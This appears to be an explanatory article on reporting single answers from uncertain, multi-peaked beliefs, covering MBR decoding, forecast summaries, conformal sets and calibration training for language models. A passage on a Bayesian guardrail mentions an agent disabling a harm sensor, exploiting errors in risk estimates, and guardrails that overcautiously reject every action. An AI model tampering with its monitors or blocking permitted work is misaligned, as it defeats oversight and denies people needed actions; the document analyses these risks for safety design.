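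The test of the remedies used 350,000 replies that a model wrote to 3,000 prompts, with 25 replies of each kind per prompt. The kinds differed in emotion, purpose (such as asking or informing) or format (such as a list or a paragraph). Each method was scored by how often its chosen reply was also the one that MBR decoding would choose among replies of the same kind. Standard MBR decoding chose such a reply for 36% of prompts with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, another neural measure. The cut-off raised these figures by 12 and 6 percentage points, and the other two remedies raised them by 28 to 39 points.

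That test measures whether a reply represents its group well, which is close to what the remedies are designed to do. Eikema and colleagues therefore also tried them on ordinary requests, using a 13-billion-parameter model, 30 samples per request and another model as judge. On AlpacaEval, standard MBR decoding already won 96.5% of comparisons with an older model's replies, and the remedies changed this by at most half a percentage point. The other test, MT-Bench, compared the replies with GPT-4o's.

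| Requests in MT-Bench | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Weighting by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| Several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The cut-off's 90% on the first turn amounts to only 11 more wins, because MT-Bench has just 80 conversations. The same method did slightly worse than standard MBR decoding on the longer conversations. Eikema and colleagues also looked for larger gains on requests where the sampled replies varied more in kind, and found no clear trend. We would expect such a trend if avoiding compromises were the main reason for the improvement. So there is stronger evidence that the remedies prevent compromises than that this is why they won more comparisons.

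### Building an answer from the samples

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, construct an answer that the model may never have written. A program converts each output into a simpler form suited to the task, such as a label, a set of items or a network of facts, and then computes the Bayes estimate in that form. If the answer is a set and the loss counts wrongly included and wrongly omitted items, the estimate includes every item that appears in at least half of the samples.

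Tomov and colleagues tested this with 20 samples per question on four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. On questions with several correct answers, the constructed set had 10% to 18% fewer such errors than beam search. It was also always better than the single sample that scored best on the same loss. The gains were largest where the samples disagreed most. When the sets were scored by F1, which balances omissions against false inclusions, the gains were much smaller, between 0 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

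TriviaQA questions have one correct answer, so the method reduces to majority voting. Its error rate was within half a percentage point of beam search's for every model, and the two apparently agreed on the most probable answer most of the time. Matching the decoding to the loss can't help much when ordinary decoding already finds the right estimate.

Whether a constructed answer makes sense depends on whether the samples are competing answers or parts of one answer. Tomov and colleagues give the example of asking which oceans border the USA, where their reference answer includes both the Pacific and the Atlantic. The samples are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". No ocean appears in half of them, so the constructed answer is the empty set. This makes two errors against the reference answer, while "Pacific" or "Atlantic" alone makes only one. Tomov and colleagues describe the empty set as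 the model abstaining because it is too uncertain, which would be sensible if only one ocean could be right.

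## Which single answer can a reader rely on?

An answer can have the smallest expected loss and still mislead the person who reads it. Someone who opens the catalogue sees one age for the photograph but not the loss function used to choose it. For the reader to rely on that age, it must be a value that could be true and lead to a good decision. It should change little when the evidence changes little, and it should combine correctly with other estimates. The reader also has to know which summary of the posterior it is, such as the mean or the mode. No summary meets all these requirements when the posterior has two distant peaks.

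### The tests applied to the photograph

The table compares four possible reports. "Mode" means the typical age of an original, since "original" is the more probable account of the print. The table uses this definition instead of the highest point of the density because that point depends on the units of age.

| Report | Chance that it fits the true account | Change when the probability of a reprint rises from 49% to 51% | Do estimates for several photographs add up? |
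|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 34 years | None, it fits neither | 0.8 years | Yes |
| Median, 44.2 years | 60% | 25.5 years | No |
| Mode, 50 years | 60% | 40 years | No |
| Random draw | 52% | Varies even without new evidence | Yes, if drawn together |

Despite its 52%, the random draw lands within two years of the truth 20% of the time, compared with 16% for a report of 50, because two ages from the narrow reprint peak are usually close together. But the draw's expected error is 21.8 years, compared with 18.9 for a report of 50.

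The jump from 50 to 10 matters most to someone who compares answers over time. If a small software update moves the probability of a reprint from 49% to 51%, the catalogue entry changes by forty years, and a curator would naturally assume that new evidence had been found. The jump is nearly harmless to someone who acts only once, because at 51% against 49%, naming the less probable account lowers the chance of being right by only two percentage points. Some decisions also have to change abruptly, such as the robot's choice between left and right at the obstacle. Reporting a random draw has a different fault, because two draws from the photograph's posterior give different accounts 48% of the time even when the evidence hasn't changed.

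If an original is worth $1,000 and a reprint nothing, a photograph with a 60% chance of being an original has a mean value of $600, while its median and mode are both $1,000. Two such photographs with unrelated histories are worth a total of $0 with probability 0.16, $1,000 with probability 0.48 and $2,000 with probability 0.36. The mean of the total is $1,200, which is the sum of the two separate means. The median and mode of the total are both $1,000, but the two separate medians add up to $2,000. A dealer who bought a hundred of these photographs at their median values would pay $100,000 for a collection probably worth between $50,000 and $70,000.

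Means can be added even when the photographs are related, but random draws can be added reliably only if the system draws the answers together. If both prints came from one box, so that either both are originals or neither is, separate draws would still call exactly one of them an original 48% of the time.

But people also do calculations other than adding up. Suppose prints are valuable only when they are over 30 years old, and the system reports an average age of 34 for one print. Someone who looks up the value of a 34-year-old print will write down $1,000, although the expected value is still about $600. The system should have averaged the print's possible values instead of its possible ages.

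### The case for each summary

The mean suits anyone who will add or average many estimates, such as an insurer or a museum planning its budget, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. For them, it doesn't matter that no print is 34 years old. A reader with only one photograph has no other estimates to offset the error.

People who favour the median usually point to its resistance to extreme values. A commenter in *Metaculus and medians*, a forum discussion of the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that one absurdly high prediction can pull up the mean of all the predictions but has little effect on a median that counts each user equally. This is an advantage when the extreme value is a mistake or a joke, but not when it is a real possibility. For example, the median loss is zero when there is a 40% chance of losing a million dollars and a 60% chance of losing nothing.

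The mode is right more often than any other single answer from a list, whether the list contains names or numbers. But it may still be right only 40% of the time, as with the director of *Fight Club*, and it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be.

The argument for reporting a random draw depends on there being many readers. If a thousand people ask about the same print and the system always reports the mode, all of them are told "original" and none learns that it might be a reprint. With random draws, about 400 are told "reprint", so the group receives both answers. That helps if they compare answers. But each reader is less likely to get the right answer than if the system reported the mode, and can't tell from one draw what the others were told.

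### The same beliefs can produce different numbers

A reader can correct for a summary's weaknesses only if they know which summary it is. *Different questions can have different answers* (2015) gives the example of Manhattan apartments, whose mean price was $1.7 million, $120,000 above the previous peak in 2008, while the median was $0.98 million, $15,000 below its 2008 level. Whether apartments had become more expensive therefore depended on the summary used, and neither choice was a mistake.

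Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, point out that people who request forecasts rarely say which summary they want. They ask for a "prediction" or a "best prediction" without defining "best". Forecasters may therefore choose different summaries, so comparing their numbers may not show whether they hold the same beliefs.

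Suppose three AI systems have the same posterior for the photograph's age, but one reports the highest point of the density, one the mean and one the median. Their answers are 10, 34 and 44.2 years, so they seem to disagree by decades. A reader who averages the answers gets 29.4 years, which is not a meaningful summary of the posterior. A fourth system that is certain the print is 34 years old seems to agree perfectly with the one that reported the mean.

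Averaging several predictions guarantees a squared error no larger than the average of their individual squared errors, whatever the truth is. This follows from the arithmetic of squares, so it holds even when the average is an impossible value. A good score for the average is therefore weak evidence that it describes what anyone believes.

### What forecasters report in practice

Engelberg and colleagues could compare forecasters' point predictions with their probabilities because one long-running survey of American economic forecasters asks for both. Respondents divide their probability among ten ranges of growth and ten ranges of inflation. The study used 3,173 responses from 116 forecasters between 1992 and 2004.

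The probabilities a forecaster gives to ranges of outcomes limit where the median and mean can be. Suppose a forecaster gives inflation a probability of 0.2 of being between 0% and 1%, 0.2 between 1% and 2%, 0.3 between 2% and 3%, 0.2 between 3% and 4%, and 0.1 between 4% and 5%. The median must be between 2% and 3%. The mean must be between 1.8% and 2.8%, which are its values when all the probability is at the bottom of each range and at the top. If this forecaster predicts 1.5%, they are reporting neither the median nor the mean.

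Most predictions fell within the limits. In the first quarter of the year, when the forecasters were least certain, 17% of the growth predictions could not have been the mean, 25% could not have been the median, and 15% could not have been the mode, assuming the mode lies in the most probable range. By the fourth quarter, these shares fell to 6%, 10% and 8%.

The predictions that could not have been the mean mostly made the economy look better. For growth, 73% of them were too high, and for inflation, 94% were too low. This was partly habit, since forecasters whose inflation prediction was below the limits for the mean in one quarter did the same in the next quarter 33% of the time, compared with 10% for those whose prediction had been within the limits. Engelberg and colleagues do not know why the predictions were too favorable.

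The survey cannot show how forecasters would summarise two distant peaks, because they rarely faced that problem. In three-quarters of cases the mean, median and mode had to be within 1.5 percentage points of each other, and no forecaster put all the probability on two ranges that did not touch.

Dimitriadis and colleagues used forecast errors to infer whether people report their mean, median or mode. If people report their mean and use their information well, their errors should average zero, and nothing they knew when they made the forecast should predict those errors. If they report their median, they should overestimate as often as they underestimate. The test for the mode uses a smoothed approximation that gives partial credit for near misses.

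They applied these tests to 3,916 forecasts that Americans made of their own earnings four months ahead, in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A test that used only the average error ruled out the mean but not the median. A test that also checked whether the size of the forecast predicted the error ruled out both, leaving only the mode and summaries very close to it. Growth forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own staff fit the mean but not the median or the mode, as one would expect, because econometric models are generally built to predict the mean.

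The evidence for the mode is weaker than it first appears. Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects bad forecasts of the mode less easily than bad forecasts of the mean or median, which may be part of why it did not reject the mode. They also assumed at first that all respondents used the same summary. When they separated respondents by age and income, the forecasts of younger people with below-median incomes fit none of the summaries, and those of people with high incomes fit many.

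A laboratory experiment supports the same reading more directly. In *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, Kröger and Pierrot showed people the distribution a number would be drawn from and asked for their best guess of that number. Most guesses were close to the mean, median or mode, and a majority corresponded to the mode. Only 5% were based on a percentile, a group that includes the median.

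When ordinary people give a best guess, they often seem to mean the most likely value. They may well assume that a machine's best guess means the same, although these studies concern people who make predictions, and people who read predictions could expect something else. If readers do assume this, they would mistake the mean reported by a system trained on squared error for the most likely age. For the photograph, that mean is 34, which is among the least likely ages.

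### Asking for a named summary

Whoever requests a forecast can prevent this confusion by following Gneiting's rule and disclosing the loss or naming the summary they want. His simulated asset prices show how much can go wrong otherwise. When Gneiting measured each error as a percentage of the true value, the pessimist, who always forecast 0.05, had an average error about one-eighteenth of the informed statistician's. When he measured it as a percentage of the forecast, the optimist, who always forecast 5, had the lowest average error of the three.

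Gneiting then added a forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge and also knew which loss would apply. This forecaster matched the statistician on squared error and beat all three rivals on the other measures. When errors were measured as a percentage of the true value, the winning forecast was practically zero, 0.0000000001. Gneiting warns that this measure favours severe underestimates, yet 52% of respondents in a 1995 business survey he cites were using it.

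The best estimate of the photograph's age depends on whether percentage error is measured against the true age or the reported age. Gneiting shows that for errors measured against the true age, the best report is the median of a reweighted posterior, in which each age's probability density is divided by the age. This gives young ages more weight, and the best report is about 10.3 years. For errors measured against the reported age, each density is multiplied by the age instead, and the best report is about 49.7 years. A developer who asks for "the smallest percentage error" therefore hasn't specified whether the system should lean towards a reprint or an original.

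Publishing several labelled summaries is another way to avoid confusion. The Bank of England's Inflation Report of August 2019 gave the mean, the median and the mode, as Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler mention. In his 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, explains why they differ. The committee that sets interest rates can judge that inflation is more likely to turn out above the central forecast than below it. The mode then stays in place while the mean moves above it, so a reader who sees both can tell the direction of the risk. For the photograph, a reader could tell from the three numbers that the posterior is not a simple bell curve, but not that it has a second peak at 50.

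The evaluation of a forecast should also match its label. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the Bank's central forecasts changed from the mean to the mode in the early 2000s. The report evaluates these modal forecasts by their squared error, which is smallest for the mean, and checks whether the errors lean in one direction. If the risks are lopsided, even a perfect forecast of the mode would fail that check. This mismatch probably matters little compared with the recent shocks. The typical error in one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points before the pandemic to 3.7 after it, and the Bank attributes most of the peak error to energy prices and other global factors.

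The Bank of England warns that the "mode" of its forecasts may not be the outcome its committee considers most likely, because the forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect. Bernanke's review recommended moving away from the single central forecast. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations, as MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reported.

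### When one kind of error costs more

Many readers would rather be wrong in one direction than in the other. Suppose each year of underestimation costs u and each year of overestimation costs v. By the same reasoning that gave the median under absolute loss, raising the report a changes the expected cost at the rate

v P(y < a) − u P(y > a)

At the minimum this rate is zero. Writing P(y > a) as 1 − P(y < a) and rearranging gives

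P(y < a) = u / (u + v)

Suppose the penalty for an error is proportional to its size, with one rate for estimates that are too low and another for estimates that are too high. The best estimate to report is then a quantile. The share of the probability below it should equal the rate for low estimates divided by the sum of the two rates. If the rates are equal, that share is one half and the quantile is the median.

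For the photograph, a modest difference in how bad the two errors are can move the best report from one account to the other. If underestimates are twice as bad as overestimates, the share is 2/3 and the best report is 49.2 years. If overestimates are twice as bad, the share is 1/3 and the best report is 11.0 years. The switch happens when overestimates are 1.5 times as bad, because the share then equals the probability of a reprint, 0.4.

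With squared errors, the same doubling has a smaller effect. The best report, which Gneiting calls an expectile, moves from 34 years to about 40 if underestimates count double and to about 27 if overestimates do. Both values are still in the gap, so they are implausible, like the mean.

A quantile chosen to suit one reader's losses can badly mislead another. Someone who receives "11 years" without knowing those losses would take it as evidence for a reprint, although the system gives an original the higher probability. Gneiting quotes a later paper by Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who suggest that some human forecasters also report quantiles based on their own unequal losses. That might explain some of the optimistic predictions.

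### A diagnosis and the other 30%

Suppose an AI system examines a patient with meningitis and gives a probability of 70% to a viral infection and 30% to a bacterial one. Antibiotics work only against the bacterial kind, which can kill quickly. For illustration, let leaving a bacterial infection untreated cost 100 and giving antibiotics needlessly cost 5, with no cost for the right choice. If p is the probability of a bacterial infection,

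expected cost of waiting = 100p

expected cost of treating = 5(1 − p)

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a bacterial infection and a 70% chance of a viral one. Leaving a bacterial infection untreated has a loss of 100, and giving antibiotics for a viral one has a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 30 for waiting and 3.5 for treating. A doctor who acts on the mode, "viral", and withholds antibiotics chooses the option with almost nine times the expected loss. If p is the probability that the infection is bacterial, treating is better when 100p > 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 4.8%.

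A random draw from the posterior would do better than the mode, but only because it sometimes contradicts the more probable diagnosis. The draw is "bacterial" 30% of the time, and a doctor who followed it would have an expected loss of about 22, which is still far worse than always treating.

Adding a confidence figure, as in "viral, 70%", does not solve the problem, because it leaves out what the other 30% is. If all of it is bacterial, the doctor should treat. If 28% is a harmless condition that antibiotics would not help and only 2% is bacterial, the expected loss is 2 for waiting and 4.9 for treating, so the doctor should wait. The answer and its confidence are the same in both cases, but the right decisions are opposite. Even "viral, 95%" would not justify waiting if the remaining 5% were all bacterial.

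For the doctor, the most reliable single answer is "treat with antibiotics", which is the Bayes estimate when the possible answers are actions and the loss reflects their real consequences. But it is a poor answer to any other question. A relative might take it to mean that the infection is bacterial, which is probably false. A public health officer counting bacterial cases among a hundred such patients needs the expected number, 30, but would get 0 by counting the modes and 100 by counting the recommended treatments.

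The recommendation is also only as reliable as the losses used to compute it. If the loss from needless treatment were 50 instead of 5, perhaps because of a severe allergy, the threshold would rise to one-third and the doctor should wait. A system that gives only recommendations therefore needs information about the patient's circumstances, or should at least report which losses it assumed.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

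The calculation that weighs the consequences still depends on the 30% being accurate. A system that has underestimated the probability of a bacterial infection could recommend waiting when it should not. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to allow for such errors in a guardrail, a check that runs before an AI agent acts and rejects any action whose probability of harm might be too high.

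The possible theories of the world are like a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm works if most of them agree with the right one. If the right member is in a minority, the average can be far too low. Using the highest estimate is always safe, but it lets even the least plausible member set the answer. One proposal is to use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

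In the simpler version, each observation comes independently from the same source. Let P(τ) be the posterior probability of theory τ and h(τ) the probability of harm if τ is true. The guardrail selects the theory c with the largest product P(τ)h(τ) and uses h(c) as its estimate. If t is the true theory, then by the choice of c

P(c) h(c) ≥ P(t) h(t)

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, so P(c) is no larger than P(t). The inequality can then hold only if h(c) is at least h(t), so the guardrail's estimate is no lower than the true risk. The proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

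An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, then take the highest estimate of harm among the theories they keep. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1%, for example, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0005.

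At α = 1, the guardrail keeps only the most probable theory, so it uses the posterior mode, or MAP estimate, of how the world works. As α falls, it also includes less and less probable theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward for each action, so there were 1,024 possible theories. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, they compared the new guardrails with one that averaged the risk over all theories and one that was given the true theory.

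When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent, so relying on the single most probable theory can be unsafe. When α was close to 0, there were few explosions, but the guardrail rejected almost everything and the agent earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler version was about as cautious as the guardrail with a low α, though the task violated its assumption that observations are independent.

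A plain average with a strict limit on risk also prevented all explosions, so the experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule is better. The cautious rule's advantage is its guarantee, but that holds only at cautious settings. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The limit on risk matters too, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of an explosion, has about a 93% chance of causing one.

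The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list and had a nonzero prior probability. It also assumes that someone has specified what counts as harm and that the system can compute the posterior. Bengio and colleagues list computing the posterior as an open problem, along with excess caution and the danger that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. If the list omits the true theory, more data will favour the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth, and those could still be wrong about the harm.

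Keeping several theories has a clear advantage over choosing the most probable one in one situation. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, they make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative probabilities. A system that keeps only the more probable theory might discard the one about real harm and fail to classify disabling the sensor as harmful. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories, and it can reject the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful according to the theory about real harm.

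Excess caution is a more serious problem when doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose the meningitis patient has a 70% chance of a viral infection, a 29.9% chance of a bacterial one and a 0.1% chance of a rare condition in which antibiotics are fatal. With α at 0.0005, the guardrail keeps all three possibilities. It rejects waiting because the infection might be bacterial, and it rejects treatment because the patient might have the rare condition. In the experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action, but a doctor has to either treat or wait. If a death from the antibiotics also counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 3.6 for treating and 29.9 for waiting, so the doctor should treat.

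## When should the system report more than one answer?

A doctor who must either treat or wait needs one recommendation. Most people who ask a question are less constrained, so a system can give them several possibilities, a range or a vaguer claim. It can also ask a question back or decline to answer. The most helpful response depends mainly on why the posterior has several peaks.

| Why there are several peaks | Example | Useful report |
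|---|---|---|
| One fact is unknown and the candidates are far apart | The photograph is a reprint or an original | Both possibilities, with probabilities |
| One fact is unknown and the candidates are close together | A painting dates from 1395, 1400 or 1410 | A range or a less specific claim |
| The question has two meanings | The end of *The Office* | A question back, or both answers with labels |
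| Several answers are right | A name from a picture of four people | Any one of them, without a probability |
| There is hardly any evidence | A stranger's birthday | "I don't know", and what would help |

A system has to work out which row applies, and that is hard. The best method that Nahum and colleagues tested identified ambiguous questions only moderately better than guessing would.

### A range without the gap

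The usual way to report uncertainty about a number is a central interval, which leaves out equal probability at each end. For the photograph, the central 90% interval runs from about 9 to 58 years. This interval is correct, but it includes the whole gap between the peaks, and a reader could easily take its midpoint, about 34 years, as the best guess.

The smallest region that holds 90% of the probability, called the highest-density region, has two pieces, from about 8 to 12 years and from about 41 to 59. Together they cover 22 years, compared with 49 for the central interval. *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions* (2022) gives the rule for finding this region, which is to keep every value whose density is above a cut-off and lower the cut-off until the region holds enough probability. Every year inside then has a higher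 density than any year outside, so swapping a stretch inside for an equally long one outside would lose probability. For the photograph, the cut-off is about 0.014 per year.

*Computing and Graphing Highest Density Regions* (Hyndman, 1996) recommended these regions for forecasts because they can show several peaks where an ordinary interval hides them. They are even more useful when each piece has a probability. "8 to 12 years (39%) or 41 to 59 years (51%)" shows a reader that there are two accounts of the print and which is more likely.

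Highest-density regions share some of the mode's faults because both depend on the height of the density. If the system measures age on a logarithmic scale, the region's edges move by up to about two years, though both pieces remain. The fault is more serious at low coverage. A region that needs to hold only 35% of the probability lies entirely around 10 years, where the peak is taller, so the report omits the more probable account.

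### Sets with a guarantee

A 90% region contains the truth 90% of the time only if the posterior is accurate. Conformal prediction uses past cases to get the right coverage, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

Suppose a museum has 99 photographs that experts have already identified. The museum runs the model on each one and records a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.75. For a new photograph, it reports every answer whose score would be 0.75 or less, which means every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.25.

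This works if the new photograph comes from the same source as the old ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no larger than the 90th smallest old score, so the reported set contains the true answer. A poor model raises the cut-off and so produces larger sets, but they still contain the true answer at least 90% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a large set as a sign of high uncertainty.

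For the undated photograph, the set contains both "reprint" and "original". Those are the only two possible answers, so the set is certain to be right, but the reader learns only that the system can't choose between them. The same procedure is more informative for the age. With a score based on the density, it keeps every age whose density is above a cut-off, as a highest-density region does, so the set can consist of two separate age ranges.

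The guarantee holds on average over many photographs, so coverage may fall short for those whose posterior has several peaks. If 80% of a collection is easy to date and 20% is ambiguous, the sets could contain the true date for 97% of the easy photographs and only 62% of the ambiguous ones, and the average would still be 90%. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives the example of predicting how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target, where the average coverage can be right even when the sets understate the uncertainty for an important group of candidates.

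Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that users would often prefer a guarantee for the individual case, but that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about the data. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), only the set of all possible answers would always qualify, and that set is useless. Weaker guarantees are possible, such as correct coverage within groups chosen in advance. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers software to measure how far a method falls short, and calls such checks a key missing piece in practice.

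The guarantee also no longer holds if the new photographs come from a different archive. And the set doesn't include a probability for each answer, so a reader who sees "reprint, original" can't tell whether the split is 60 to 40 or 74 to 26.

### Can a language model list its own possibilities?

A language model's list of possible answers is useful only if it matches the model's answer distribution, though asking for the list seems easier than any of this. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) devised a score in *SelfReflect* to test whether the two match.

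A good summary of many sampled answers should be as informative as the answers themselves. The test removes one word from a fresh answer by the model and has a second model, the judge, predict the missing word, once given the summary and once given 50 sampled answers. In one example, the question is who Australia's first prime minister was, and the missing word follows "Edmund". The judge assigns 70% to "Barton" and 28% to "Deakin" with the summary, compared with 78% and 18% with the samples. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many blanks and questions, so lower is better.

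In 93% of pairs, the score rated a good summary better than one that left out some possibilities or details. A language model that rated the summaries directly did so in only 47%. The score also agreed with people's choices between summaries almost as well as people agreed with each other.

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions. The table gives scores in thousandths for four of the models. The baseline is the greedy answer, which mentions one possibility.

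| Model | Greedy answer | Asked to list possibilities | Asked to reason, then list | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking for a list usually made the report less faithful than a single answer. Three of the weaker models improved by a point or two, but larger models and models trained to reason did no better. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good summaries improved the score on the training questions but not on new ones. Sampling the model 10 or 20 times and giving it the samples to summarise did work. On one model's answers, these summaries scored 88, slightly better than the 90 for summaries that people wrote (lower is better).

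Part of the explanation is that the models often have only one answer to give. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time to 71% of the questions, and for those the greedy answer is the best possible summary. But a model asked for alternatives will often supply them anyway. When asked to reason and then list, Qwen 2.5 72B mentioned several possibilities for 85% of the questions where its samples differed and for 67% of those where they agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues call the lists nearly independent of the real spread. That is a little too strong, but 67% is a high rate for listing possibilities that don't appear in the samples.

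These were open models released up to 2025, and current systems may be better at describing the answers they would give. The score also measures agreement with the model's own answers, not with the facts. Even so, the sampled summaries contained the true answer 76% of the time, compared with 71% for greedy answers.

### Training for honest confidence

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and change the reward to

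reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability. For the photograph, "original, 60%" earns 0.36 on average and "reprint, 40%" earns 0.16.

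Some proper scoring rules would teach the model to give absurd answers with 0% confidence. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, "original, 60%" would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07, while "a Roman mosaic, 0%", which is certain to be wrong, would earn exactly 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule, suitably scaled, avoids this problem.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two of the supplied paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. The new reward reduced the gap to 3 points and hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% with the ordinary reward). Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty only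 reduced the gap to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the new reward.

On six other datasets the gap was 21 points, smaller than the ordinary model's 46 but still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one such question, the confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 100%.

### Training for several answers

"Original, 60%" still leaves out what the other 40% is, which was the trouble with "viral, 70%" in the meningitis example. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, therefore train a model to write K different answers in one reply. The simplest version of their reward counts the right ones:

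reward = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is right. The expected reward is the sum of the answers' probabilities of being right, so the best list consists of the K most probable answers. A second version adds a confidence qᵢ to each answer and subtracts the average Brier score:

reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

If the system reports its true confidences, an answer with probability p contributes p − p(1 − p)/K. This also rises with p, so the best list contains the same answers, now with the right probabilities. Unlike conformal prediction, the method fixes the length of the list and does not guarantee coverage.

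Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three answers on three kinds of task. The first was medical diagnosis from a short description, where the reference answer is a list of plausible conditions. The second was questions that have one right answer but lack some of the information needed to find it. The third was short programming problems, which many programs can solve. The table compares the plain count reward with ordinary training, for which they drew three separate replies.

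| Task and training | Right answers among three | First-answer accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis, three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Incomplete questions, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| Incomplete questions, three answers | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Programming, ordinary | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Programming, three answers | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

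(The paper's formula divides the number of right answers by three, but the programming figures exceed 1, so they must be counts.)

On diagnosis, the list finds more of the plausible conditions, but its first item is right less often. The list format, rather than the training, seems to cause this eight-point drop. When Puri and colleagues asked the ordinary model for three answers, its first answer was also right 42% of the time, and the three included 0.67 correct answers on average. Training raised that average to 0.79. The count reward also doesn't encourage the model to put the best answer first, since it is the same in any order.

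On programming, both measures improved, with first-answer accuracy rising from 29% to 49%. Variety matters less for programming, because someone who wants a program needs only one that works. Some of the variety is also superficial. In the paper's example of three different solutions, two use the same method and differ only in which intermediate results they store.

In the version that rewards confidences, the stated chance that the list contained a right answer was off by an average of only 2 percentage points for diagnosis, but by 44 points for the incomplete questions. The model's three confidences almost always added up to 100%, although all three answers were wrong more than 70% of the time. A list of possibilities needs an entry for "none of these" to account for such cases.

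### Training on what readers conclude

A percentage is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, build the reader into the training. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, a reader uses it to give probabilities for the answers to a related question, and the model's reward is

log(the probability that the reader gives to the true answer)

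This score is the log loss used in pretraining with its sign reversed, applied to the reader's forecast instead of the model's next-token prediction. Its average is therefore highest when the paragraph about the photograph leads the reader to the true split of 60 to 40. The model can give percentages, use words such as "fairly sure", or name several candidates, as long as the reader ends up with good probabilities.

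Human readers would be too slow for training, so a language model replaces them. Before the reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues sample many paragraphs on each topic. Another model merges these into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears, and Band and colleagues fine-tune on the results. This is close to the sampling that worked in Kirchhof and colleagues' test.

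Readers who used text from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method made much better calibrated forecasts than readers who used text from a version trained only to be factually right, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. Both human and simulated readers showed this, and the simulated tests found the same result on science and biomedical questions. The human test favoured the method in one respect, because people were told to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text.

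The model also wrote calibrated biographies without being trained on them. But in one sample, about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, when he was born in South Africa. Naming two possible answers can mislead readers more than admitting ignorance if both answers are wrong.

### Saying less

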